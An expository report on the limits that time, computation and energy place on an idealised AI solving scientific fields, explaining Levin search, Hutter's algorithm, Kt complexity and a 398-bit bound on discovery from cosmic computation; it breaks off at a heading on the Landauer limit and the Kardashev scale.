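# Can AI Solve Whole Fields of Science? Limits Set by Time, Computation and Energy

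## What it would mean for an AI to solve a scientific field

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now prove long-standing mathematical conjectures and carry out calculations that used to take theoretical physicists months. Some developers of these systems expect AI to "solve" physics, or science as a whole, while some scientists say it cannot. The two groups often mean different things by "solve", and whether AI can do it depends a good deal on the definition.

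On 15 February 2026, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross published a 92-page online blueprint for reaching abundance by 2035, according to Daily Friend's *The Giddy Side of AI* (2026). Wissner-Gross's announcement, The Innermost Loop's *Solve Everything*, describes a framework for turning any messy domain, "from dermatology to fusion containment", into one that people can solve by applying large amounts of computing power, and it allows a decade to do so. The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) took the opposing view on 9 October 2026 in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* He argued that mathematics, like chess, runs on formal rules and so was always going to suit machines. The rest of science, he argued, advances through experiments, and AI cannot anticipate what new experiments will find.

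Frank's objection is right in one case and doubtful in another. When physicists already know the laws that govern an experiment, a good enough calculation predicts the result, and engineers rely on this every day. But reasoning cannot replace observation when the laws are unknown. The question "can AI solve science?" therefore has to be divided into narrower questions before anyone can answer it.

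### Four goals under one word

In this report, a field is *solved* when someone has answered every well-posed question of a stated class, to a stated accuracy. A question is well-posed if it specifies what would count as an answer. The class and the accuracy both matter. For example, forecasting the tide at a harbour to within ten centimetres is quite different from forecasting the height of each wave, though both belong to the study of the sea.

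In theoretical physics, AI seems close to solving one class of question, calculations that are well defined and short enough for a person to do. The field's largest questions remain open, partly because nobody has yet said what an answer to them would look like. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems that each take a leading researcher about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of them correctly, for less than $3 each on average, and exposed errors in some of the human solutions. Raju concluded that AI has "hit the ceiling of well-defined calculations that people can do". Fifty problems are only a sample, however, and they don't include calculations too long for any person.

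People who talk of solving a field usually have one of four goals in mind.

In the first sense, solving a field means finding its basic laws. FirstPrinciples, a non-profit organisation, wants to build an autonomous AI physicist that will unify quantum mechanics and general relativity, or go beyond them, by the end of 2035. In The Innermost Loop's *Physical Superintelligence*, Wissner-Gross expects solutions to start with mathematics and code and then spread through physics, chemistry and materials science to biology, because countless discoveries depend on physics. The post is about a company in which Wissner-Gross discloses a financial interest. The cosmologist Martin Rees had already given reasons to doubt that success in physics would spread this way. In Edge's *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, whose title states the belief Rees is attacking, Rees said a unified theory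 would matter only to particle physicists and cosmologists, who make up about one scientist in a hundred. People who study breaking waves, for example, treat water as a continuous fluid and do not care that it consists of H₂O. Chemistry supports Rees's argument, since chemists still run experiments even though physicists have had the equations that govern ordinary molecules since the 1920s.

Prediction is a separate goal, because getting from a law to a particular case takes a calculation that may be enormous. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (March 2024), Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems allow no shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (Hossenfelder, 2010) cites a proof that, for one infinitely extended system, nobody can derive certain large-scale properties from the fundamental ones, even in principle. Real systems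 are finite, so the proof does not apply to them directly, but it shows that someone could know a system's laws and still be unable to derive all their consequences.

A third ambition is to list every truth in the field. Such a list could never be finished, because even simple sums like 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3 go on forever. A more reasonable goal is a procedure that can answer any question in a given class, but logicians have proved that some classes of mathematical questions have no such procedure.

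The last goal is to build whatever the laws of nature allow, including the cures, materials and power plants that make up most of what *Solve Everything* promises. Understanding how something works is neither necessary nor sufficient for building it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out how it acts until the 1970s. Physicists understood the basic reaction in nuclear fusion in the 1930s, but nobody yet runs a commercial fusion power station.

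Speeding up science is different from solving a field. Kevin Weil of OpenAI said in February 2026 that AI might let people "do the next 25 years of science in the next five years", a remark that Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*, called extraordinary. Even if that happened, every field could remain unsolved, because the science of 2050 will presumably have open questions too.

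The definition of a solved field also leaves out human understanding, which some would say is the point of science. In an open letter that Frank quotes, mathematicians call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual insight. Rees makes the related point that a result can be computable without anyone being able to grasp it. Both objections are fair, but a limit on what an AI can answer is also a limit on what it can explain, so it makes sense to deal with answers first.

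### The idealised AI and its three budgets

Arguments about what AI can do often become arguments about the latest models. In early November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI had gone within a year from mostly less smart than the smartest scientists to "mostly smarter than them". *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter Than the Brightest Human* (Landymore, 2026) treated the remark as marketing. Whoever is right, evidence about the latest models is soon out of date. When Raju first presented results in September, leading models solved about 60% of the problems; by the time the full set was ready, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of it.

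An *idealised AI* avoids the difficulty. It is a reasoner that uses the best possible methods, never overlooks a useful idea, and is limited only by logic, physics, its data and its resources. Nobody has built one and perhaps nobody will, but whatever stops it also stops every real system with the same data and resources. Showing that the idealised AI could do something does not show when a real system will do it, or whether one ever will.

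The limit on data is easy to underrate. Given everything astronomers knew in 1915, the idealised AI might well have worked out general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, which accounted for a known discrepancy of about 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit. It could also have calculated that, if the theory holds, starlight passing near the Sun bends by twice the Newtonian estimate. Someone would still have had to check this by observation, as Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues did during the 1919 eclipse. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, uses this history to distinguish writing a theory from testing it, because a consistent theory can describe a universe other than ours. Farmer applies the point to both AI and human theorists, and it also applies to the idealised AI.

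New data costs time and energy, and reasoning about it costs computation. That gives three budgets.

*Intrinsic time* is the shortest time in which the process under study can yield the needed observation. It excludes thinking time, which AI has already cut greatly. Kagan-Kans writes that, according to one physicist, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 10 hours to reproduce the core of a doctoral thesis that had taken a year and 500 pages of hand calculation. Intrinsic time also excludes delays that better equipment would remove. Eddington and Dyson had to wait for an eclipse to measure how the Sun bends starlight, because daylight hides the stars, but radio telescopes later measured the same bending without one. The only delay that no instrument can remove is the eight minutes or so that light takes to travel from the Sun to the Earth.

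The *computation* budget is the number of elementary steps that the search for an answer may use. The *energy* budget is the energy available for those steps and for experiments. The Landauer limit links the two budgets because it sets the minimum energy that a computer must give off as heat for each bit it erases.

A *hard problem* is one whose answer needs a very large amount of computation, such as whether White can force a win at chess. The rules fit on a page, no experiment would help, and as far as anyone knows, only the calculation is missing. A *slow problem* needs little computation, but solving it means waiting for something to happen or for a signal to arrive. One example is whether a star 100 light-years away is flaring today. Anyone with a suitable telescope can find out in a century, but even a far more intelligent observer could not find out sooner, because no signal travels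 faster than light.

Some problems are both hard and slow, such as finding a drug that prevents dementia at eighty when given to people at forty. The number of possible molecules is vast and their effects on the body are difficult to calculate, though more computers help with this. Confirming that a drug works takes forty years, unless some early sign in the body reliably stands in for the disease, and more computers do not shorten that wait.

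### Bits, verifiers and short programs

A bit is a choice between two options, so *n* bits can take 2ⁿ values. Ten bits give 1,024 possibilities, 20 bits give about a million, and each further bit doubles the number. The simplest way to solve a problem is *exhaustive search*, which means trying every candidate answer until one passes the check. A machine that tests a billion billion candidates a second can test roughly 2⁸⁵ in a year, so a search over 100 bits would take it about 40,000 years. A machine a billion times faster would finish that search in about twenty minutes, but would need about 40,000 years to search 130 bits. Each *order of magnitude*, or factor of ten, in speed adds only about 3.3 bits, so even enormous improvements in hardware only modestly increase the size of problem that exhaustive search can handle.

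Exhaustive search needs a *verifier*, a procedure that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. Mathematics has very good verifiers. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge developed the proof with Anthropic's Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Within a day the organisations behind Lean had certified both the statement and the proof, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). On 25 November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity, written with GPT-6 Astra. The theory reproduces several accepted results, such as the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. Physicists dispute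 the proposal, and no program can certify that it describes the real world.

Outside mathematics, the final verifier is usually an experiment, which runs at the speed of the process under study. Even a perfect formal verifier checks only the statement it is given, not whether that statement matches the intended claim. Anthropic published a Claude-written proof in complexity theory on 23 November, and according to the paper, only AI readers had judged whether the Lean statements matched the informal claims.

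The *description length* of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. The choice of programming language changes this number by at most a fixed amount. A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length, while a record of a million coin tosses almost always has one of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than store the whole list. An object that looks complex can still have a short description. Rees mentions the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate figure that a few lines of code can draw. Description length matters for science because short answers are easier to find than long ones. Levin search, a method that runs all programs in parallel and gives shorter ones more time, guarantees this.

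Computer scientists also sort problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. Testing whether a number is prime belongs to P.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a verifier can check in polynomial time. The problem of deciding whether a large Sudoku grid has a solution is in NP, because anyone can quickly check a completed grid, however long it took to fill in.

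Every problem in P is also in NP, and most researchers believe that some NP problems are not in P, but nobody has proved it. Thousands of problems across science and industry are NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Murtagh (2026) notes in *Is All Math Solvable?* that a fast algorithm for Sudoku could also break the encryption that protects the digital economy.

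### Guarantees and proofs of impossibility

A *guarantee* states that a particular method will succeed within a particular budget. For example, the machine described above will search 85 bits in about a year, whatever the problem, if each check is quick enough. A *proof of impossibility* states that every method will fail within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. The absence of a guarantee is not a proof of impossibility, though people often treat it as one. Solving chess by examining every line of play would take too much computation, but a cleverer method might skip most of the lines. There is often a wide gap between what the best guarantee covers and what the best impossibility proof excludes, and many of the interesting questions lie in it.

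Proofs of impossibility are rare because they must rule out every possible method. The November proof from Anthropic, and a separate one that OpenAI released at almost the same time, establish that VP and VNP, algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different classes. This means that certain expressions cannot be computed efficiently using only addition and multiplication. The proofs do not settle P versus NP, where a method may use other operations.

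In the physical sciences, Hossenfelder distinguishes between what the laws of nature forbid, what is possible in theory but not in practice, and what is merely not yet possible. Her example of the second is detecting gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. A detector the size of Jupiter would not register a single graviton in the lifetime of the universe, and improving it would make it collapse into a black hole. But any proof about nature depends on assumptions that no one can verify with certainty. The Coleman–Mandula theorem appeared to forbid a whole family of theories in particle physics until physicists found a loophole, which led to the large research programme of supersymmetry. Hossenfelder concludes that scientists can never know that a limit is fundamental, only that it holds to the best of current knowledge.

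That conclusion is sound for physics, but it does not apply to theorems of pure mathematics, which make no claim about the world. Nor does it mean that all physical limits are equally secure. The second law of thermodynamics has survived well over a century of tests, so a bound that follows from it is more secure than one that follows from a single detector design, which may last only until someone thinks of a better detector.

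## Levin search: what a universal problem-solver is guaranteed to find

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, a two-page paper famous for showing that certain search problems are what computer scientists now call NP-complete. The paper also presents Levin search, a single method that solves every problem whose answers are easy to check. On each such problem, it is as fast as the best specialised method, apart from a constant factor.

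That theorem stayed almost unknown for years, partly because Levin published it without a proof, according to *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues*. Levin (2022) recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov found the idea of an optimal search too abstract and wanted the result about NP-complete problems published instead. For an idealised AI, though, the theorem on optimal search matters more, because its guarantee covers problems that nobody yet knows how to approach.

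### How the search shares out its time

Levin search needs a fast verifier. Formally, it takes a quickly computable function *f* and a result *x*, and looks for an input *w* such that *f*(*w*) = *x*. For factoring, *f* multiplies numbers, and for theorem-proving, *f* maps a proof to the statement it proves.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) starts with two methods for solving a problem, where nobody knows which is faster. Alternating between them, one step each, takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin search likewise divides its time among all possible programs. A program *l* bits long gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the total time, because infinitely many programs cannot all have equal shares. A one-bit program would get half the time, and a ten-bit program would get about a thousandth.

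These fractions must not add up to more than one, and they don't if no program is the beginning of another, just as no telephone number is the beginning of another. Suppose we write a program by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular program of *l* bits is 2⁻ˡ. Because no program is the beginning of another, the same tosses can't produce two different programs, so the chances of all programs add up to at most one, a result called Kraft's inequality.

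Levin's bound follows at once. Let *p* be any program that finds the answer, *l* its length in bits, and *t* the number of steps it takes, including the steps for checking its output. Since *p* gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time, it finishes by the time the whole search has made

2ˡ × *t* steps.

The search may stop earlier if another program succeeds first. Nobody has to know *p* beforehand. The bound holds for every successful program, so the one with the lowest value of 2ˡ × *t* sets the limit.

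An ordinary computer cannot run infinitely many programs at once, so the search proceeds in phases. Levin's two-page paper does not spell out these phases, and *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) says only that the phased procedure "may be" what Levin was referring to. In the version in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), phase *i* runs every program of at most *i* bits. A program of *l* bits gets at most 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps, which must also cover checking its output. If no output passes, the next phase restarts every program with twice as many steps.

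| Phase | Steps for each 1-bit program | Each 2-bit program | Each 3-bit program | Each 4-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | none | none |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Kraft's inequality implies that the allowances in phase *i* add up to at most 2ⁱ steps, so phases 1 to *k* together take at most 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵏ < 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps. The program *p* succeeds in the first phase that allows it at least *t* steps, which is phase *l* + log₂ *t*, rounded up. Starting over in each phase therefore doubles the number of steps compared with the parallel version, and the rounding can as much as double it again, but both factors are small compared with 2ˡ.

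For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, including checking, the bound is 2²⁰ × 1,000, or about a billion steps. In the phased version, the program succeeds in phase 30, where its allowance is 1,024 steps, and the total stays below 2.2 billion. An ordinary processor can run that many in seconds. A 100-bit program with the same running time succeeds in phase 110, and its bound is 2¹⁰⁰ × 1,000, or about 1.3 × 10³³ steps. A machine running a billion billion steps a second would need 40 million years. The increase comes entirely from the 80 extra bits that the search has to guess.

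The guarantee holds only if an answer exists. If there is none, Levin search runs forever, and even a very long run without an answer does not prove that none exists.

The time *t* also includes the check. When the verifier is a forty-year drug trial, even a 20-bit search means up to a million trials. Running them one after another would take some 40 million years. They could all run at once in forty years, but that would require a million groups of patients.

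Experiments are also noisy, which Levin's original setting ignores. Hernández-Orallo adapts the search to uncertain tests by repeating each one until the candidate reaches a chosen level of confidence, but warns that with so many candidates, some will pass by chance. By phase 30 the search may have tested a billion programs, and a test that wrongly passes one bad candidate in twenty would let through roughly 50 million. Requiring seven independent passes in a row brings the expected number of false answers below one. Noise is therefore a manageable problem if the repeats are independent, since each one offsets a roughly twentyfold increase in candidates, or about four bits of search. But repeating a test won't correct a flaw in the apparatus that favours the same wrong answer every time.

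### Kt complexity

Taking the logarithm of Levin's bound turns the product into a sum, and the result is a measure of how hard an answer is to find. The *Kt complexity* of an answer is the smallest value of

*l* + log₂ *t*

over all programs that produce it, where *l* is again the program's length and *t* its running time. The 20-bit program above gives its answer a Kt of at most about 30, the 100-bit program a Kt of at most about 110. One extra bit of length counts for as much as a doubling of the running time. Hutter's definition leaves the check out of *t*, while Levin counts it in. Levin search goes through candidate answers in order of increasing Kt, and it reaches everything up to complexity *k* in roughly 2ᵏ steps.

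Description length alone would be a poor guide to difficulty because it ignores running time. Every provable theorem has a proof with a fairly short description: "go through all possible proofs in order and stop at the first one that proves this statement." This program is hardly longer than the theorem, but it may run for longer than the age of the universe, and Kt takes that running time into account.

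The length of an answer is also a poor guide to how hard it is to find, since, as Levin points out, a short proof can be harder to find than a long one. Unlike most measures in complexity theory, Kt also applies to single problems, so we can ask how hard it is to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, not only how hard theorems are to prove in general.

Finding square roots illustrates the constant factor in Levin's theorem. The task is to find *w* such that *w* × *w* equals a given number. Suppose that the shortest program that calculates square roots has 300 bits. If *w* has 100 bits, a program that just prints those bits is only a little over 100 bits long, so Levin search will probably find that program first. If *w* has 10,000 bits, the printing program is too long to be found first, and Levin search will instead find the root after about 2³⁰⁰ times the running time of the 300-bit program. The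 method is optimal in the sense that this factor stays the same however long the number is. But 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰, so Levin search would not finish in any practical amount of time, while a pocket computer can do the same calculation almost instantly.

### Hutter's algorithm

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter removed the multiplying factor, though his method has its own drawback. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) searches for proofs about programs instead of testing the programs' outputs. The user supplies an exact specification of the problem, which may be a correct but very slow program. The algorithm then runs three processes in parallel.

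One process uses a tenth of the machine's time to list all proofs in some formal system, looking for proofs that a program always gives the specified answer and that its running time never exceeds a stated bound. A second uses another tenth to calculate those bounds for the input at hand and keep track of the lowest. A third uses the remaining eight tenths to run the best program found so far for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, switching to a better program whenever one turns up. The output doesn't need to be checked, because the program has already been proved correct.

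If *p* is any program with such a proof, and *t* is its proven time bound, Hutter's algorithm finishes within

5*t* + *d* × (time to calculate *t*) + *c*.

The factor of 5 arises because the trial runs double in length each time, so the unfinished runs and the final one together take at most 4*t* steps, and they get only 80% of the machine's time. The constants *c* and *d* depend on *p* but not on the input. For a large enough input, the algorithm is therefore only about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, as long as the bound *t* is quick to calculate. For instance, the algorithm would use a faster way to multiply matrices even if no mathematician had discovered one.

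But *c* is enormous. To reach a proof of a given length, the algorithm must first go through all the shorter ones, so *c* is at least 40 × 2ᵐ⁺¹ steps for a proof of *m* bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which would fill about two lines of text, *c* would already be around 10³⁰³. Real correctness proofs are much longer. The algorithm needs to take these steps only once, but no computer could ever finish them.

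*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) combines the two methods and derives a factor that grows only with the square of the proof's length. But the derivation assumes that the search stops within the running time of the program it is looking for. The search needs about 2ᵐ steps to reach an *m*-bit proof, so it still takes time exponential in the proof's length, and the assumption holds only for inputs so large that 2ᵐ steps no longer matter.

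Schmidhuber, who has built practical systems on these ideas, regards the optimality of Levin's and Hutter's algorithms as something of an academic exercise. Both optimality results ignore constant factors, which determine whether a search finishes in a practical amount of time. Hutter also concedes that the theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems, which include many of the largest open questions in physics.

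### From the universe's operations to 398 bits

In *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, Özkural (2015) works out how large the constant could be, given the resources of the whole universe, for *induction*, the task of finding the process behind a set of data.

The calculation starts from a quantity that Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine induction, called the *conceptual jump size*. Let *H* be the length in bits of the shortest program that exactly reproduces the process, including the probabilities of its outcomes if it is a random one. Let *t* be that program's running time. Coin tosses would produce the program with probability 2⁻ᴴ. The conceptual jump size is the running time divided by this probability:

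*t* ÷ 2⁻ᴴ = *t* × 2ᴴ.

This is Levin's bound with the shortest program as *p*. According to Özkural, the search takes between one and two conceptual jumps. The upper limit is two because the search runs in phases.

Özkural then replaces time with energy. If every elementary operation uses the same amount of energy, and one run of the right program uses an amount *E*, the whole search uses between *E* × 2ᴴ and 2*E* × 2ᴴ. As with time, this is because the right program gets only a fraction 2⁻ᴴ of the operations, and therefore of the energy, while wrong candidates use the rest. The factor 2ᴴ does not depend on how many joules an operation uses, so more efficient hardware lowers only *E*.

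Another version of the theorem adds the energy in the mass of the computer's memory (*E* = *mc*²) and multiplies that by 2ᴴ as well. This looks too pessimistic, because a search that tests candidates one after another can reuse the same memory.

The last ingredient is an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd. As Özkural reports it, the whole universe may have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations, on 10⁹⁰ bits, in its entire history. Özkural makes the most generous assumption possible about the right program, that running it costs a single unit, and requires the search to fit into Lloyd's budget:

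2ᴴ⁺¹ ≤ 10¹²⁰.

The base-2 logarithm of 10¹²⁰ is 398.6, so *H* can be at most 397.6. A search that started from nothing and used every operation in cosmic history would be guaranteed to find a process only if the shortest description of that process fitted into about 398 bits, or some 50 characters of ordinary text.

A factor of ten changes the limit by only about 3.3 bits, so the limit hardly depends on most of its inputs. Even if running and checking the right program takes 10²⁰ operations instead of one, the limit drops only to about 331 bits.

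The choice of programming language is a more serious problem. Changing the language can alter description lengths by up to a fixed amount, which may well be a few hundred bits. That is negligible for an object of a billion bits, but the entire limit here is only 398 bits. In an earlier paper, Özkural proposed using the laws of physics themselves as the reference computer. This settles the choice in principle, but nobody can tell how many bits a given theory has until someone writes it in that language.

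Özkural finds the result somewhat encouraging. Very simple universal computers exist, so the basic law of physics might have a description well under 398 bits. If it does, the universe has existed long enough for a search to find it.

### Is 398 bits a ceiling on knowledge?

Levin's bound is an upper limit on search time, so the search will take no more than 2ˡ × *t* steps. This guarantees success below 398 bits, but it doesn't prove that the search will fail above that. The corollary therefore doesn't set a limit on what any intelligence could ever find out.

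Özkural is mostly careful on this point, writing that without prior information a more complex process would have been "unguaranteed" to be discovered. But Özkural also describes the paper's energy theorem as a lower bound on the energy required "for optimal induction", which invites the stronger reading. "Optimal" here refers to Levin search, which is optimal only up to a constant factor, and that factor is 2ᴴ itself. So little follows from the theorem about a method that improves on Levin search by exactly that factor. Even for Levin search the lower bound can fail, because the search may first find a longer program that runs faster, or one that is good enough without being exact.

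People have assumed before that a problem requires as many steps as the known methods take. Kolmogorov challenged mathematicians with the common belief that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes on the order of *n*² steps, as the method taught in school does. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method, and Andrei Toom improved on it until the number of steps was nearly proportional to *n*. Levin concludes that common sense is an unreliable guide to how hard a computation must be.

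A search can also get past 398 bits in ordinary ways that require no mathematical surprise. One is to use data. Suppose a theory has twenty numerical constants, each known to ten decimal digits. The constants alone take more than 660 bits, so a search without data would have no guarantee of finding the theory. But physicists measure the constants, and a program that adjusts them until the equations fit the measurements can be short and reasonably fast. The guarantee depends on the Kt complexity of the answer *given* everything in the problem statement, which may be far below the description length of the answer alone.

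Another way is to solve the problem in parts. Hernández-Orallo notes that if an answer consists of two pieces of *a* and *b* bits, and the verifier can confirm each piece separately, the search has to go through about 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ possibilities instead of 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. If a 400-bit answer splits into ten separately checkable pieces of 40 bits, the number of candidates falls from about 10¹²⁰ to about 10¹³, which a single modern processor could handle.

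Some problems do have a limit that no search method can overcome. Suppose the answer is 500 random bits and the verifier is a sealed box that replies only yes or no. Each failed check rules out one candidate and reveals nothing about the others. After 10¹²⁰ checks, the chance of having found the answer is at most 10¹²⁰ ÷ 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10³¹, for any method. The proof relies on counting candidates, not on Levin's theorem. Few verifiers are sealed boxes, however. The searcher can usually read the verifier's rules and look for a shortcut, and in experimental science a wrong theory normally fails by a measurable amount, which gives the theorist some information about where to look next.

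The 398-bit limit applies only when a discovery needs all its new bits at once, with no sign of progress on the way. The idealised AI then has to try possibilities blindly, and 500 bits is too many to find that way. The limit doesn't apply if experiment or proof can check the same 500 bits in instalments.

If Levin search used 10¹²⁰ operations without success, that would show that no program short and fast enough to satisfy 2ˡ × *t* ≤ 10¹²⁰ finds the answer, where *l* is the program's length in bits and *t* is the number of steps it takes. A 500-bit program that finds the answer in 1,000 steps might still exist, and anyone who already had it could run it in a microsecond.

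### What prior knowledge is worth

Özkural's limit applies to discovery "without any a priori information", but scientists always have some prior knowledge. Solomonoff saw in the 1980s that such knowledge could shorten the search. As Chedid explains, a machine can store its solutions to earlier problems and let new programs refer to them instead of writing them out again. With a library of 1,024 stored routines, each reference takes ten bits. A program that joins eight routines of 200 bits each would take 1,600 bits from scratch, far more than a search using all the computation available in the universe could be guaranteed to find. With the library, it takes 80 bits, plus a few to connect the routines.

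Schmidhuber tried this out with a system called the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, which shares its time among programs much as Levin search does but keeps and reuses what it has found. Its first task was to write strings of some number of 1s followed by the same number of 2s, and it found a general method in about a third of a day on a personal computer. Its next task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. Within a few more days, it found a program that works for any number of disks by reusing parts of its first solution. For 30 disks, the solution takes more than a billion moves. These were toy problems, and Schmidhuber had chosen both the order of the tasks and the basic instructions, but the experiment shows that a search of this type can reach a very long answer by finding a short program.

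*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) gives an exact limit on how much past experience can help with problems that have a verifier. It models the solver as a system that proposes lines of reasoning with certain probabilities, as a language model does. It defines the "proper time" to the solution as *T* ÷ *P*, where *T* is the number of steps in the successful line of reasoning *h* and *P* is the probability that the system proposes *h*.

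Proper time is the number of steps a search takes divided by its probability of success, so lucky guessing doesn't count as a saving. Suppose the answer is a string of *n* bits that only trial and error can find. A machine could try all 2ⁿ strings. It could also guess the first *k* bits at random and then try all continuations, which takes only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps but succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The proper time of this second method is 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ, the same as for trying every string.

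Now let the system learn from a body of data *D*, and suppose that afterwards it proposes the same line of reasoning with a higher probability. The number of steps *T* has not changed, so the search is faster by the ratio of the new probability to the old. A probability of 2⁻ˡ corresponds to a description of *l* bits, and the logarithm of the ratio is therefore the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of *h*. Information theorists call this quantity the *algorithmic mutual information* of the data and the solution, written *I*(*h* : *D*). In the best case, with ideal compression,

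log₂ (speed-up) = *I*(*h* : *D*).

Achille and Soatto admit that the proof is simple algebra once proper time is defined, but the consequences are large. Ten relevant bits in a prompt, a few words at most, can make a search about 1,024 times faster. A complete plan removes the guessing and leaves only the time it takes to carry out the plan.

The theorem shows how far knowledge moves Özkural's line. If a solver's data share *I* bits with the solution, a search within the universe's budget is guaranteed to succeed up to about 398 + *I* bits. The 398 bits are the largest single step beyond what the solver already knows, and each success adds to the knowledge it can use in the next step. This limit is very generous, because a 60-bit step takes about 10¹⁸ trials and Lloyd's budget would allow some 10¹⁰² steps of that size.

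Irrelevant data do not speed up a solver, and even relevant data help only up to a limit. Achille and Soatto prove that if one process generates both the past tasks and the new one, the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the description length of that process. In a very simple world, a solver soon learns all there is to learn, and further examples no longer make it faster. They conclude that learning helps most in a complex world, even though a simple one is quicker to learn. To support the claim that the real world is complex in this sense, they cite measurements on human writing, in which the information shared between one stretch of text and the next keeps growing with the length of the stretches. These measurements do not establish whether data from physics or biology behave the same way.

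The results have two limitations that matter for science. First, they cover only problems with a verifier, a restriction that Achille and Soatto call "admittedly narrow", since in most real problems the solver must also learn from data what a good answer is. Second, nobody can calculate *I*(*h* : *D*) in advance, because description length is not computable in general and the solution *h* is not yet known. The theorem explains why a solver that has learned from relevant data is fast, but a funding agency cannot use it to determine whether the existing literature contains enough information to cure a given disease.

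### Brute force without insight

The same equation links faster search to learning, which unfortunately means that a system under no pressure to be fast has no need to learn. Achille and Soatto use the term "savant" for a model with unlimited computing power whose training rewards only correct answers. It could score perfectly by trying possible answers until the verifier accepts one, without learning any reusable ideas. Their example is chess, where training is necessary only to find the best move sooner.

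Suppose an untrained search for some answer would take 2⁶⁰ steps. A system limited to 2⁴⁰ steps must have learned at least 20 relevant bits before it can count on succeeding, while one allowed 2⁶⁰ steps need not have learned anything. As systems are allowed more steps, their benchmark scores may therefore rise while the insight behind each answer shrinks, so Achille and Soatto recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation instead. They also propose training models with a penalty for the time they take, which many developers of reasoning models already do to save money.

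This is a possibility theorem, not a finding about present-day models, which work under tight resource limits. The warning applies most strongly to an idealised AI with computing resources on a cosmic scale. Such an AI could answer a whole class of questions by brute force, which would count as solving the field by the definition used here. But each answer would require the full search, and the AI would have no head start on the next class of questions.

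### Levin's case for modest constants

Levin questions whether the constants in universal search are as large as most computer scientists assume. Human brains, Levin argues, "evolved on jumping in trees, not on writing math articles", yet people have proved Fermat's Last Theorem and predicted the Higgs boson. Since evolution cannot have prepared brains for these particular tasks, Levin concludes that they must have a built-in method of guessing that is both quite universal and quite efficient, and that the constants therefore cannot be so large.

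Levin acknowledges that each unnecessary bit that a programming language adds to a program doubles the search time, so an efficient universal search would need a language with almost no waste. He suggests that human brains may share such a language, since people largely agree on which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, but adds that "this is just a feeling".

The argument gives some reason to doubt that universal methods must be useless, but it is weaker evidence about search that starts with no prior knowledge. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came after more than three centuries of work and drew on several branches of mathematics that Fermat had never heard of. Levin acknowledges that such proofs are the collective work of many people, but replies that computers can search the same papers, so access to them cannot explain why people were better at finding proofs. Computers were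 still poor at this when Levin wrote. The AI proofs of 2026 show that machines can now do it, but the systems that found them had first learned from the mathematical literature. Their success fits Levin's view that good general guessing is possible, and it fits equally well with Achille and Soatto's view that the speed comes from information already in that literature.

Levin would like to replace the feeling with a theorem, and has posed a precise question about problems such as *3-colouring*, where the task is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. This problem is NP-complete, so every other search problem reduces to it. Levin's theorem already guarantees that some algorithm for it is optimal up to a constant factor, meaning that no rival can beat it by more than that factor, even on a selected set of networks. Nobody knows how small the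 factor can be. He asks whether every 3-colouring algorithm can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of networks, or whether there is a "perfect" one that no rival beats tenfold on any such set.

As Levin says, any reasonable constant would do in place of ten. The definition of time needs some care, since a machine can appear faster merely by doing more work in each step. If a perfect algorithm exists, there is a method for all search problems that leaves little room for improvement on 3-colouring, and the astronomical factor in Levin's bound would reflect a crude method of proof more than the extra time a universal method needs. If none exists, then for every algorithm there are infinitely many networks on which another algorithm is at least ten times faster.

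## The Landauer limit and the Kardashev scale: how much computing energy can buy

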